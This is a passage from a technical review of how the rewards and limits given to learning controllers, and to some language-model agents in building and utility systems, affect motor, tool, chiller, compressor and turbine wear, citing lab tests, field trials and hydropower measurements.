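### Drone tests with smoother commands

Mysore and colleagues tested their remedy on a racing drone with four rotors. The reward for Neuroflight, an earlier learning controller for the drone, already included a penalty for abrupt motor commands. According to a companion paper, *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020), that penalty subtracted at most 100 points a step, while staying on target with low motor output could add nearly 1,000. Only one of dozens of trained controllers could fly the real drone, and the motors ran so hot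 that the team cut test flights short. That controller's commands oscillated most strongly at about 330 cycles a second. If it issued commands at a rate similar to the group's newer controllers, about 730 a second, its commands reversed at almost every step.

The remedy, called CAPS, puts the penalty into the training of the neural network instead of the reward. Training maximises

$$J - \lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\| - \lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\|$$

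where *J* is the usual training objective and π(s) is the command that the controller gives for the readings *s*. The first penalty, weighted by λ_T, is the difference between consecutive commands. For the second, weighted by λ_S, the algorithm adds a little random noise to the readings to get s̄ and compares the two commands. The algorithm can calculate both penalties directly from the network, whereas it has to estimate the effect of a reward by trial and error.

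The companion paper keeps smoothness in the reward but multiplies the scores for accuracy, smoothness and thrust instead of adding them. A very low score for one then makes the whole reward low, however good the others are. The table gives results from real flights. A lower oscillation score means smoother commands. PID is a conventional controller, a PI loop that also reacts to how fast the error is changing.

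| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Average current (amps) | Oscillation score (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| First CAPS penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Second CAPS penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both CAPS penalties | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |
| Multiplied reward | 4.20 | 5.86 | not given |

CAPS cut the current by 79% compared with Neuroflight but followed the pilot's commands less accurately. The multiplied reward saved almost as much current as CAPS and followed commands more accurately than Neuroflight, so the drone could spare its motors without losing accuracy. If the currents were steady, Neuroflight would have heated the battery's internal resistance about 22 times as much as CAPS.

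Mysore and colleagues report that the motors ran noticeably cooler, but they give no temperatures. They also credit CAPS with reducing wear, which they did not measure. The current is good evidence of less heating, but it doesn't show how much longer a motor would last.

The gap between simulator and reality explains only part of Neuroflight's problems. Even in the simulator, its oscillation score was 3.23, eleven times the PID controller's, so this measure would have given some warning before the first flight.

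Engineers often smooth a conventional controller's output with a filter. When Mysore and colleagues filtered a trained network's output in the simple task, the network overcompensated for the unfamiliar delay the filters introduced, and with one type of filter it lost control completely.

### Newer smoothing methods

Later methods mostly change what the penalty compares. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced Grad-CAPS, which penalises changes in the rate at which commands change, so a steady ramp adds little to the penalty. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) adds a penalty on commands that differ from those expected from the previous state. *POISE* (2026) instead smooths the critic, the part of the learning system that predicts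 future reward. On six simulated tasks, it reduced oscillation scores by an average factor of 5.9.

Ahn and colleagues keep only the first CAPS penalty and increase its weight gradually, so the controller learns the task before it has to move smoothly. They prove that this penalty also limits how much commands can differ between two states that lead to the same next state, because training pulls both commands towards the command given in that next state. Across five simulated tasks and two learning algorithms, oscillation scores fell by 63% on average.

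In the next test, a real robot arm had to hold its end within 10 centimetres of a target for one second. It succeeded on 3 of 36 targets without smoothing, 18 with CAPS and 26 with the new method. When the arm had to put down a cube, it succeeded on 4 of 10 attempts without smoothing, 6 with CAPS and 5 with the new method, and both smoothing methods cut the oscillation score by about 90%.

On the drone, though, commands were about seven times as rough with the first penalty alone as with both. Ahn and colleagues did not test a drone, so engineers who want to drop the second penalty on a new machine should check the result with that machine's sensors. None of these newer studies ran motors or gears until they wore out.

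### Motors that overheat under steady loads

Smooth commands can still ruin a motor if they require too much torque for too long. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) worked with a four-legged robot that shuts itself down when any of its twelve motors reaches about 86 °C. With a learned controller that had no temperature term, the robot walked for 19 minutes carrying 5 kilograms before it shut down. The controller's reward already penalised mechanical power and uneven sharing of power between joints, but one overloaded joint can still trigger the shutdown.

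Training episodes last seconds, but motors take tens of minutes to heat up. An extra 10 watts of heating warms a motor by only half a degree in 20 seconds but eventually adds about 20 degrees. Ségas and colleagues therefore fitted a thermal model to two runs of a real robot and used it to calculate the temperature each motor would reach if the robot kept its current gait indefinitely. Their reward mainly penalises the hottest of these predicted temperatures, so heat that will build up later lowers the controller's reward immediately.

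With the new controller and the same load, the robot walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out. Its hottest motor stayed 14 degrees below the limit, although the room was 4 degrees warmer than in the first test. The model assumes that faster walking cools the motors, so Ségas and colleagues calculated the cooling from the commanded speed. This way, the controller could not reduce its penalty by making the robot walk faster than commanded.

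An earlier approach, in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026), penalised overheating based on estimates of how hot the motors were at the time. According to Ségas and colleagues, it let the robot walk with a 3-kilogram load for 27 minutes instead of 7. But the robot kept a cautious posture even when its motors were cool, which made it worse on slopes and stairs.

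Designers still write many physical limits by hand, one part at a time, so these limits don't directly protect parts that the designers leave out. *OmniXtreme* (2026) penalises the controller when a humanoid's knees brake with more than 150 watts. *SafeFall* (2025) protects a falling robot with load limits for each joint, taken from the hardware's specifications.

### Teaching a robot to make its tools last

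Wu and colleagues put an estimate of remaining useful life directly into the reward. Their robot arm used plastic tools to push a 2-kilogram object across a carpet or to open a door. Finite-element analysis divided each simulated tool into small pieces and calculated the stress in every piece, and Miner's rule turned the stresses into damage. If *D* is the damage that one attempt does to the worst-affected piece, the tool's remaining life is

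$$\eta = \frac{1}{D} - 1$$

An attempt that uses up a thousandth of the tool's life therefore leaves enough for 999 more like it.

The designers need to know what counts as a long life before they can scale the reward, but they can calculate a tool's life only after the robot has used it. A fixed scale works badly. With the reward 1 − 1/η, for example, extending the life from 1,000 attempts to 8,000 raises the reward only from 0.999 to 0.9999, which gives the controller almost no incentive to make the tool last longer.

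Wu and colleagues rescale the reward as training proceeds:

$$R_{\text{life}} = \frac{\eta - \eta_{\text{low}}}{\eta_{\text{high}} - \eta_{\text{low}}}$$

The two bounds come from the 5th and 95th percentiles of the tool lives in recent successful attempts, and they move gradually so that the reward does not jump. A failed attempt earns no life reward, because otherwise the arm could preserve the tool by never touching anything. The algorithm also credits part of the final life reward to earlier steps, so that the controller can learn which movements caused the damage.

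In the simulated pushing task, the tools lasted 1.33 to 8.01 times as long as they did under a controller rewarded only for doing the task. A third controller, rewarded for low torque at the end of the arm, did less well overall, because even a gentle push can wear the tool by concentrating stress in a thin part.

These simulated gains are measured with the same damage formula that the controller learned to optimise, so the real tests are stronger evidence. The team 3D-printed two of the tool designs, cut small notches in them to make them fail sooner, and repeated each task until the tool broke or the test reached a preset limit. The table gives the average number of successful uses over three trials.

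| Task and tool | Rewarded for the task only | Also rewarded for tool life | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 | 1.99 times |
| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | over 900 | over 3 times |
| Door, tool 1 | 611 | over 1,900 | over 3 times |
| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 | 1.57 times |

There was a gain in all four cases, and with three trials each, the differences were much larger than the scatter. But the simulator predicted a 6.49-fold gain for the second tool in the door task, about four times what the robot achieved. The stress model was better at identifying weak places than at predicting lifetimes. In the pushing task, the tools that broke did so close to where the model predicted the shortest remaining life.

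The robot cannot measure these stresses while it works. It keeps the strategy it learned in simulation even after a crack changes which part of the tool is strongest.

### Coping with worn joints

*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* addresses the different problem of how a robot can keep working after its actuators have weakened. Each joint has a health value *h* between 0 and 1, and the simulator multiplies the controller's command by that value, so a joint with a health of 0.5 carries out half of each command. A second neural network estimates every joint's health from the last ten observations and commands, and the controller uses these estimates to shift work to stronger joints.

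All the tests took place in simulation. On a two-legged robot walking on flat ground, an ordinary controller scored 14.89 on average. A controller trained with weakened joints scored 16.86, and one that also received health estimates scored 52.14, so the estimates accounted for most of the improvement.

The controller does not learn to prevent wear. The simulator chooses the health values at random and normally keeps them fixed during an episode, so commands don't affect joint health, and the reward has no wear term. Shifting work to healthier joints may even wear them out sooner, because a motor that takes on 50% more torque produces 2.25 times as much heat in its windings. An operator who watches only the robot's performance may also miss the fault if the robot copes well. The health estimates could help if the robot reported them to maintenance staff, or if designers used them to limit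 the load on a weakening joint.

### From the laboratory to the plant

Laboratory tests can establish cause and effect because researchers can repeat the same task with a fresh part and a different reward. Wu and colleagues used 24 tool tests in their comparison. A similar test with 24 of the heat-pump compressors that Ahmed and colleagues describe would cost €48,000 in compressors alone and could take years even with constant cycling.

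The finding most likely to apply to other equipment is that a controller's reward can change how long equipment lasts with little effect on task performance. The size of the gain in lifespan probably won't be the same, since it was 1.57 times for one plastic tool and more than 3 times for another opening the same door.

The type of damage may also differ. A supervisory controller that acts every five or fifteen minutes can start a chiller too often, or change setpoints so that the valves below it keep moving, but it cannot shake a motor hundreds of times a second. A penalty on changes in its commands might reduce the chiller starts and the valve movement. Like the fan penalties in the simulated office, though, it would not necessarily distinguish a start from a change of speed.

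Small parts also heat and cool quickly and fairly evenly, so they undergo little of the thermal stress that each start causes in a power-station turbine. Notches speed up cracking enough for a test to finish in hundreds of uses, but they do not speed up creep or a battery's chemical ageing to the same degree. A controller that passes such a test could still shorten a machine's life through damage that takes years to appear.

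## Live trials in buildings, data centres and utilities

Few learning controllers have run equipment in regular use. The most fully described trials used the chiller reward mentioned earlier, the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step. Engineers from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, report these trials in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). At one site, a learning controller ran a chiller plant that served several buildings on a university campus. At the other, it ran the cooling for a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The method came from Google's data centres, where a similar algorithm had controlled the cooling, but at these sites the controller had more equipment to manage and demand for cooling changed more often.

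Each trial lasted three months. The learning controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, so weather and demand were similar for both. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover, grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group. The learning controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had retuned the existing rules beforehand, so the saving over a typical plant might be larger.

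Some of the saving came from making the cooling towers work harder. The towers shed the building's heat outdoors and send cooler water back to the chillers. Making this water colder took extra power at the towers, but it saved more at the chillers. It may also have reduced wear on the chillers' compressors and increased wear on the tower fans. The colder water was closer to the minimum temperature that many chillers require, below which oil may not return properly to the compressor. Luo and colleagues don't publish their full list of limits, so it is unclear whether the controller had to respect this one.

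### How the controller chose its settings

Every five minutes, the controller went through four steps.

1. It generated up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied every fixed limit on commands. Each combination had 12 parts, including water temperatures, a flow rate and the number of pumps to run.
2. Ten neural networks, trained on the same records from different starting points, predicted the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes. They also predicted the highest or lowest value that each of 24 sensor readings would reach.
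3. The controller discarded any combination that seemed likely to push a reading past its limit.
4. It carried out the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a margin for uncertainty.

For a reading with an upper limit *u*, a combination survived the third step if

$$\mu_c + \alpha\,\sigma_c \le u$$

and the fourth step picked the survivor with the smallest

$$\mu_E + \alpha\,\sigma_E$$

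Here μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation, for the reading *c* or the energy use *E*. The team set α to 1. The table shows the calculation for three invented combinations, with a limit of 45 °F on the chilled water.

| Combination | Water temperature (°F) | With margin | Power (kW) | With margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.6 ± 0.3 | 44.9 | 400 ± 5 | 405 | Chosen |
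| B | 44.2 ± 0.5 | 44.7 | 390 ± 20 | 410 | Allowed, but scores worse |
| C | 44.7 ± 0.6 | 45.3 | 370 ± 10 | 380 | Discarded |

About 5% of the time, the controller explored instead by subtracting the energy margin, which favours B because B might use much less energy. The results went into the next day's training.

The margins protect the plant from unfamiliar settings, since the networks' predictions tend to differ for combinations that were rare in their training data. They do not protect it from wear, because all ten networks could make the same correct prediction of the energy used by a setting that also shortens a pump's life. The 15-minute horizon excludes slow damage even more completely than the discounting in Ahmed and colleagues' heat-pump study, where the effective horizon was about 25 hours.

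The limits on readings were also only as reliable as the networks' predictions. In early versions, these predictions often didn't depend on the settings at all, because the existing controller had rarely varied many of them and so the records contained little evidence of their effect. The team checked later versions against a few dozen known relationships, such as the extra power that a second chiller uses when demand is low. They also stopped training on data from days when the existing controller was running, although those days made up most of the data.

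### Limits that managers could recognise but not list

The controller needed a written version of what the building managers knew about their plant. After many discussions with Trane and the managers, the team arrived at 59 limits on commands and 24 on sensor readings. A manager could look at a particular situation and say whether it broke a limit. Listing every possible violation in advance was much harder, and the managers had never had to express limits mathematically. One limit on a temperature T amounted to

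$$T \le \min\{C,\; 3 + \max[A,\, \min(B, S)]\}$$

where C is a ceiling and S moves in a straight line from B to A as another quantity changes. If A is below B, the formula keeps S between the two and then adds 3 degrees. The values behind these letters were a mixture of measurements and numbers that the managers chose and might later change.

Some of the limits conflicted, so at certain steps no combination of settings satisfied them all, and control went back to Trane's rules. The engineers also compared the two controllers' decisions and found that the existing controller took actions that the new one's limits ruled out. They reviewed these cases with Trane and relaxed the limits responsible.

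Both of these warning signs point to limits that are too tight. A missing limit doesn't cause this kind of breakdown, because it never leaves the controller without options. Comparing the controller's decisions with the old rules could still expose a missing limit, since a controller that exploits one is likely to depart from those rules. But new behaviour also produces the savings, as with the colder tower water, so an engineer would have to check whether the equipment could tolerate each departure for 20 years.

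A written limit also applies only to the sensor it is set on. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45 °F. This saved energy, and Luo and colleagues consider it a useful correction for poor calibration. If the main sensor had been faulty instead, the controller could have sent out water that was too warm while every reading stayed within its limit.

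The plant's management system also checked each command and could alter it. Control returned automatically to the old rules if the learning controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, and staff could take over at any time. Someone then had to switch the learning controller back on by hand. The automatic safeguards depended on written limits, so only the staff could have responded to a limit that nobody had thought of.

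### Who decided when the chillers started

The team kept the two decisions most relevant to chiller wear, including how many chillers to run, away from the neural networks. To prevent rapid cycling, a limit allowed chillers to switch on and off no more than once every two hours. Stopping a chiller therefore required a forecast that the others could meet demand for the next two hours, but the networks' horizon was only 15 minutes. The engineers wrote rules for the number of chillers, based on expert advice and past data, and left the other settings to the learned part of the controller. Wong and colleagues' simulated two-level agent divided the work in a similar way, but it learned both levels.

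The other decision was the order in which the chillers start and stop, which affects how running time is shared among them. The plant had to balance running time over several weeks, and the order could change only every few weeks. A controller choosing the order would have had to predict weeks ahead, so the team left that choice out of the controller's actions.

The trials therefore don't show what a controller rewarded only for saving energy would do if it could start chillers freely. They also don't show how much of the saving came from learning, because the hand-written rules for the number of chillers may have contributed, and Luo and colleagues had no time to test the parts of their system separately. The learned part chose how many pumps and cooling towers to run. The paper describes no minimum time between starts for those machines, although the 59 limits may have included one.

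### A heat pump with two decisions an hour

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in simulation and installed it in an occupied house in Madrid. From 24 March to 5 April 2026, it set the temperature of the water leaving the heat pump and opened or closed the valves of the underfloor heating. The reward covered discomfort and power use. Most rooms stayed comfortable, and the main exception was one area that was briefly up to 1 °C too warm.

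The team limited the controller to two decisions an hour to avoid frequent compressor starts. In simulation, up to 12 decisions an hour had brought little improvement because a heated floor responds slowly. If every decision switched the compressor on or off, two decisions an hour would allow one start an hour. At the rating that Ahmed and colleagues assumed, the compressor would then last about 17 years, compared with less than three at 12 decisions an hour.

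However, the controller only chose a water temperature, and a heat pump's own controls normally start and stop the compressor to maintain it. If most of the valves close, little water keeps flowing, and a heat pump can warm it within minutes and then cycle several times between the controller's decisions. Manjavacas and colleagues observed that the water temperature stayed near 34 °C and suggest that this steadiness could extend the equipment's life, but they don't report how many times the compressor started. A count would have been especially useful for that fortnight, because the weather was mild and sunny, and heat pumps tend to cycle most when a house needs little heat.

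The trial in the house included no period with a conventional controller for comparison. Manjavacas and colleagues say they had already established the savings in simulation, but the simulations they present compare learning algorithms only with each other. The reward did not include a penalty for compressor starts, which they leave for future work.

The trial also revealed problems that had not appeared in the simulator. The valves' relays sometimes lost their Wi-Fi connection, so a valve could stay in the wrong position until the next decision half an hour later. When the floor did not warm up at once, occupants adjusted the heating again, which could work against the controller and cause unnecessary heating. Limiting the controller's decisions does not prevent these extra adjustments.

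### Hotel valves that the controller has not yet moved

The valve controller in *From Data to Valves* has run in shadow mode since 19 September 2026, so the hotel's existing system still moves the valves. The new controller has more protection against wear than the chiller and heat-pump controllers. Its reward includes a penalty proportional to the size of each valve movement. It also has fixed rules, outside the learned part, that training cannot loosen. These limit valve movement to 10 percentage points every five minutes, make the valve hold its position for a time, and filter out very small changes.

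The first version learned in a simulator fitted to the hotel's records. Its engineers later abandoned the simulator, partly because it often missed the valves' effect on room temperature. Its energy predictions also followed the historical pattern whatever the controller did. On 26 of 45 units, predicted energy use tended to fall as the valve opened, whereas in the real data it tended to rise. A controller trained in the simulator could therefore have been rewarded for opening valves that it should have closed. The engineers corrected the energy model, then replaced the simulator with a method that learns each night from the building's records and stays close to the earlier controller's behaviour.

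During its first weeks in shadow mode, the controller mostly recommended fully open or fully closed valves on one group of units it had not trained on, despite the penalty on movement. If it had been in control, the fixed rules would have made a full swing take at least 50 minutes. Running it in shadow mode first let the engineers see this pattern before it moved any valves.

### What language-model agents may do

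In work published up to late 2026, language models in plant control mostly advised people or set targets for other controllers. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of heating and cooling published between 2023 and March 2026. They judged none of the systems ready for industry, and none had been in sustained operation. Fifteen studies concerned control, and 12 of those were done entirely in simulation. The strongest evidence came from a real office, where a language model chose temperature settings over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks and cut energy use by 47.9%. Many of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the review is a better guide to what engineers have allowed language models to do than to what current models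 can do.

Neubauer and colleagues class a role as high-risk if the model issues commands that directly affect safety and no human approves them. One of their examples is deciding the order in which equipment runs. No study in the review gave a model such a role. Comfort setpoints count as low-risk, which makes sense for safety but less for wear, because a setpoint that keeps moving up and down can start a compressor as often as a direct command can.

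Research on water systems gives some models more authority, though only in simulation. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) let a language model control seven sewer pumps in a simulation of a city in eastern China. The agent read weather warnings and started pumping before the rain arrived. In ten simulated storms, it reduced flooding and sewer overflows by 69% to 91% compared with the existing rules, which respond only to the water level. *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models should not command pumps directly, because they can propose infeasible settings and respond too slowly. Its language model predicts demand, and a separately trained controller runs the equipment. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) put a group of agents in charge of a simulated wheat crop for 241 days.

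| System | Setting | What the language model decides | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office trial reviewed by Neubauer and colleagues | Real office | Temperature setpoints | Human involvement |
| Tian and colleagues | Simulated sewers | Which pumps run | Final check, with the old rules as a fallback |
| Wen and colleagues | Simulated water network | Expected demand | A separate controller sets pumps and valves |
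| Kaushik and colleagues | Simulated wheat field | Irrigation and fertiliser | Fixed check on type and amount |
| *From Data to Valves* | Hotels (planned) | Fault triage, reports and help with setting up | No authority to command valves |

Only Tian and colleagues' safeguard deals with wear. It reuses the last recommendation until new monitoring data arrive, so that the agent does not keep adjusting the pumps and damaging them. This probably helps least during a storm, when the data change constantly and the pumps work hardest. The paper does not report how often the pumps started. Wen and colleagues' objective covers pressure and energy, and their limits cover pressure and flow, so extra pump starts would be penalised only for the energy they used.

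Most of the public information about AI agents at real water utilities comes from vendors. Xylem Vue, which supplies water-management software, says in Water Online's *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges* (October 2026) that it builds governance into the layer that controls the model's access to a utility's operational systems. It also says in Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations* that a person must validate certain critical decisions. Both statements describe the product's design and don't show what any particular utility permits. Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook* says an industry guidebook on where such agents have worked and where utilities should avoid them is due in January 2027.

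There is even less information about power stations. In *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), Mark Robens of Siemens Energy says that AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected operational data. This general principle does not specify which commands an agent may give. A search in late 2026 found no published trial in which a language-model agent commanded a power station's equipment.

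### An untested question about unstated limits

The same search found no controlled test of whether a language-model agent respects wear limits that nobody has stated. The closest experiment, in *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), had a model regulate temperature with a heater and a fan. One version of the prompt made minimising fan use the first priority, ahead of reaching the target temperature. That can show whether a model follows a stated preference, but not whether it would limit fan use without being asked. The wheat simulation lasted long enough for slow effects to matter, but it measured yield and water and fertiliser use, not the condition of any equipment.

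Either result is plausible. A language model has probably been trained on maintenance manuals and engineers' advice, so it may have learned that compressors should not restart every few minutes. A controller trained only on a reward for saving energy gets no such information. But the language model may still give little weight to frequent restarts if its instructions cover only the electricity bill. It also has no record of how many times a particular machine has started unless someone provides one.

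Researchers could test in simulation how an agent's instructions affect how often it starts equipment. They would give the agent the same simulated plant under three sets of instructions: one that doesn't mention wear, one that includes the equipment manual, and one that states a maximum number of starts. Switching equipment on and off would have to save money in the simulation, for instance because electricity prices rise and fall every 15 minutes. Otherwise, the agent might avoid it for reasons unrelated to wear. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with different wordings. When Tian and colleagues replaced parts of their prompts with synonyms, control performance varied by about 5% even for the steadiest of four models.

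### What a trial of a few months can reveal

The chiller trials are good evidence that a learning controller can save energy on real equipment when engineers give it limits and a fallback. They are much weaker evidence about machine life. If a chiller can survive 50,000 starts and the old rules start it twice a day, starts alone would wear it out in about 68 years. A new controller that used the full allowance of one start every two hours would wear it out in about 11. But in a three-month trial on alternate days, the new controller would run the chiller for only about 45 days and make at most 540 starts, roughly 1% of the total, which is too little wear for anyone to notice.

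The owner might still save money overall. If the plant draws 500 kilowatts on average and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 9% saving is worth $108 a day. Ten extra starts a day on a $200,000 chiller would cause $40 of wear. If three chillers each made ten extra starts a day, the wear would cost $120, more than the saving.

Alternating controllers daily can also hide damage. Both controllers run the same chillers, so if one makes a chiller less efficient, energy use rises for both, and the percentage difference between them may hardly change. Chillers also lose efficiency over months and years as dirt and mineral scale build up, which makes it harder to tell whether a controller caused any additional decline. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day, so the controller would have adapted to a deteriorating machine.

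The same design is excellent for counting starts because it compares two controllers on one machine in similar weather. Luo and colleagues could have published each controller's starts per day with the energy figures, but did not. The hotel engineers also plan to alternate days once their controller takes over the valves. They calculate that they need about four weeks to measure a 10% energy saving with reasonable confidence, and about four months for a 5% saving. That would also give them time to compare valve movements.

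Published trials probably also give too favourable a picture. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence on real deployments as "narrower" than the rest of the field's, and much of it comes from companies with an interest in the technology. All of Luo's team worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, and several of Manjavacas's colleagues work for a company that is developing the heating controller commercially. Both papers describe practical difficulties openly, but a company whose controller had worn out a customer's chiller would have little reason to publish the case and might never learn of it. The chiller would probably fail years after the trial, and the repair record would be more likely to list the broken part than the controller.

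## Measurements of wear on power stations that follow the grid automatically

Power stations have run under automatic control for decades, long enough for slow damage to appear. Their controllers generally do not learn. In a hydropower plant, a governor follows a fixed formula with settings that engineers choose in advance. In a coal or gas plant, people or a conventional dispatch program decide when to start the boilers and turbines, usually by looking for the cheapest way to meet demand. Wear on these plants therefore shows what can happen over the years when a control objective leaves out wear, but not how learning affects the equipment.

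### How a governor moves a turbine

A power grid holds a steady frequency, 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe, only while generation matches demand. When demand exceeds generation, the frequency falls. Primary frequency control corrects this within seconds. Each participating plant has a governor that measures the frequency and adjusts the plant's output. In a water turbine, the governor turns the guide vanes, a ring of adjustable blades that control how much water reaches the runner. The runner is the wheel that the water drives. Kaplan turbines, which are common on rivers, also turn the runner's blades to stay efficient as the flow changes.

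For slow changes in frequency, a typical governor follows

$$\Delta y = -\frac{\Delta f}{b_p}$$

where Δy is the change in guide-vane opening as a fraction of its full range, Δf is the frequency error as a fraction of 50 Hz, and b_p is a setting called the droop. With a droop of 4%, a fall of 0.1 Hz (0.2%) opens the vanes by 5% of their range. Halving the droop doubles the movement.

The grid frequency is never quite steady, so the vanes never stop moving for long. *Performance Assessment of Linear Models of Hydropower Plants* (2021) points out that conventional governors contain no model of the mechanical loads this causes. These governors therefore do not model wear as a limit.

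Yang, Norrlund and colleagues (2016) took guide-vane movement as their main index of wear. They simulated it with governor models that they had checked against measurements, and fed in real frequency records. A later paper, Yang, Norrlund and colleagues (2018), in *Burden on hydropower units for short-term balancing of renewable power systems*, covers the runner blades too and uses two indicators. The first is the distance travelled,

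$$Y = \sum_i |y_i - y_{i-1}|$$

where y_i is the position at sample i. The second is the number of movements, counted as changes of direction. Bearings lose material roughly in proportion to distance, while each reversal loads the mechanism again and adds to fatigue. Both indicators are proxies. Yang and colleagues leave their relation to actual damage and maintenance intervals to future work.

### What dead bands and filters save, and what they cost

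A dead band stops the governor from responding to frequency errors below a set size. A low-pass filter smooths the frequency signal so that the governor responds less to fast ripples. Suppose the frequency ripples by 0.02 Hz either side of 50 Hz once a minute, and a governor with a 4% droop moves the vanes to follow it fully. The table compares this movement with the extra power the plant supplies when the frequency falls by 0.1 Hz and stays there.

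| Setting | Travel per day (full strokes) | Reversals per day | Extra opening after a lasting 0.1 Hz fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58 | 2,880 | 5%, promptly |
| Low-pass filter, 30-second time constant | 17 | 2,880 | 5%, about two-thirds of it within 30 seconds |
| Dead band of 0.02 Hz | 0 | 0 | 4%, promptly |

The filter reduces travel by 70% but delays the response. The dead band stops the movement entirely, but the plant then no longer corrects small errors, so other plants have to correct them or the frequency gets worse. On a real grid, a filter also removes some reversals. Fast ripples occur on top of slower swings, and once the filter has shrunk the ripples, they no longer turn the vanes back.

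Yang and colleagues tested a more selective method on models of two Swedish Kaplan turbines, using a day of measured Nordic frequency. The guide vanes responded as usual, but the runner blades stayed still until the governor's target angle had moved by a set amount, 3% on their scale. This "floating" dead zone greatly reduced blade movement and lowered efficiency by only about 0.03%, although it made the grid's frequency slightly less steady. With the most responsive governor setting, fixing the blades in place lowered efficiency by more than 1.9% and disturbed the frequency more than the dead zone did.

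An owner can also combine the dead zone with a more responsive governor. In one comparison, this combination steadied the frequency more than a less responsive governor without a dead zone did, and the turbine's power output moved only slightly more. A plant can therefore reduce wear on its runner blades without becoming less useful to the grid.

### A river turbine with a small battery

The most direct field evidence comes from Vogelgrun, a French plant on the Rhine with four 35-megawatt (MW) Kaplan turbines. Each turbine must be able to raise or lower its output by up to 4 MW within 30 seconds to support the grid. *Hybridization of a RoR HPP with a BESS* (2023) describes a battery added to one of the turbines. The turbine follows a filtered frequency signal, and the battery supplies the difference. The battery delivers only 650 kilowatts and stores 370 kilowatt-hours, whereas a battery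 working alone would need about 6.4 MW and 6.4 megawatt-hours by the paper's rule of thumb.

Sensors recorded the movements of this turbine and of an ordinary one beside it. The monitoring software calculated bearing wear from the distance the blades travelled, the pressure on the bearings and a published wear coefficient. For fatigue, it calculated stresses from the pressures of the oil that moves the blades, sorted these stresses into cycles and applied Miner's rule. In the engineers' analysis of about a year of frequency control, the part most at risk of fatigue failure was a pin in the linkage that turns the runner blades.

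The project aimed to cut wear by 90%, but *Benefits of battery hybridization in hydraulic turbines* (Valentín, Presas and colleagues, 2022) found that the battery reduced travel by about 25% and fatigue damage by about 50%. Fatigue damage may have fallen more than travel because even a tiny reversal has to overcome friction in the mechanism, so removing many small movements would eliminate many load cycles but little travel.

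Engineers also lengthened the filter's time constant from 30 to 100 seconds. For a ripple that repeats every minute, this cuts the share that reaches the governor from 30% to about 10%. It has almost no effect on a swing that lasts an hour, which a battery this small could not cover anyway.

The reduction in mileage was hard to measure. Dreyer, Landry and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the mileage reduction of a Kaplan turbine hybridized with a battery*, report that comparing days with and without the battery "proved to be inappropriate" because river conditions and grid frequency kept changing. They instead ran real-time models of the plant, one for each way of operating it, and gave them all the same frequency and water levels. Changes in those conditions therefore don't affect the comparison, but the result depends on how well the models match the turbine. Valentín and colleagues compared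 the turbine's two operating modes, so differences in conditions may have affected their percentages.

The battery also takes on some of the wear. Its controller is set to hold the charge at about 60% to limit ageing. *Hybridization of a RoR HPP with a BESS* cites operating data in which lithium-ion batteries lost only 5% of their health after five years of frequency control. It also cites tests by the Italian grid operator in which some battery types lost 20% of their capacity. Neither figure separates ageing caused by the control objective from calendar ageing, which had already affected the cells the Vogelgrun team tested in a laboratory.

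### Damage that movement counts miss

Travel and reversals describe a turbine already running near its efficient range. Balancing wind and solar power often requires harsher operation, such as running at very low load or at "speed-no-load", where the turbine spins without generating power. Luleå University of Technology's *Smarter turbine control can extend hydropower lifespan* (2025) reports that the water then flows chaotically and causes damaging pressure pulsations, and that a new way of adjusting the guide vanes can reduce these pulsations.

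*Lifetime analysis of hydro turbines with focus on fatigue damage* (Nobilo, Salehi and Nilsson, 2026) reviews measurements from strain gauges, sensors that record how much a part stretches. On one runner blade, speed-no-load, in which the turbine spins at its normal speed without generating power, caused more fatigue damage than any other steady condition, especially when vapour bubbles formed and collapsed in the water. In a separate numerical study, the turbine could survive fewer start-ups than shutdowns or cycles of steady running. A turbine kept at speed-no-load every night might therefore wear out even if its governor moves the vanes very little.

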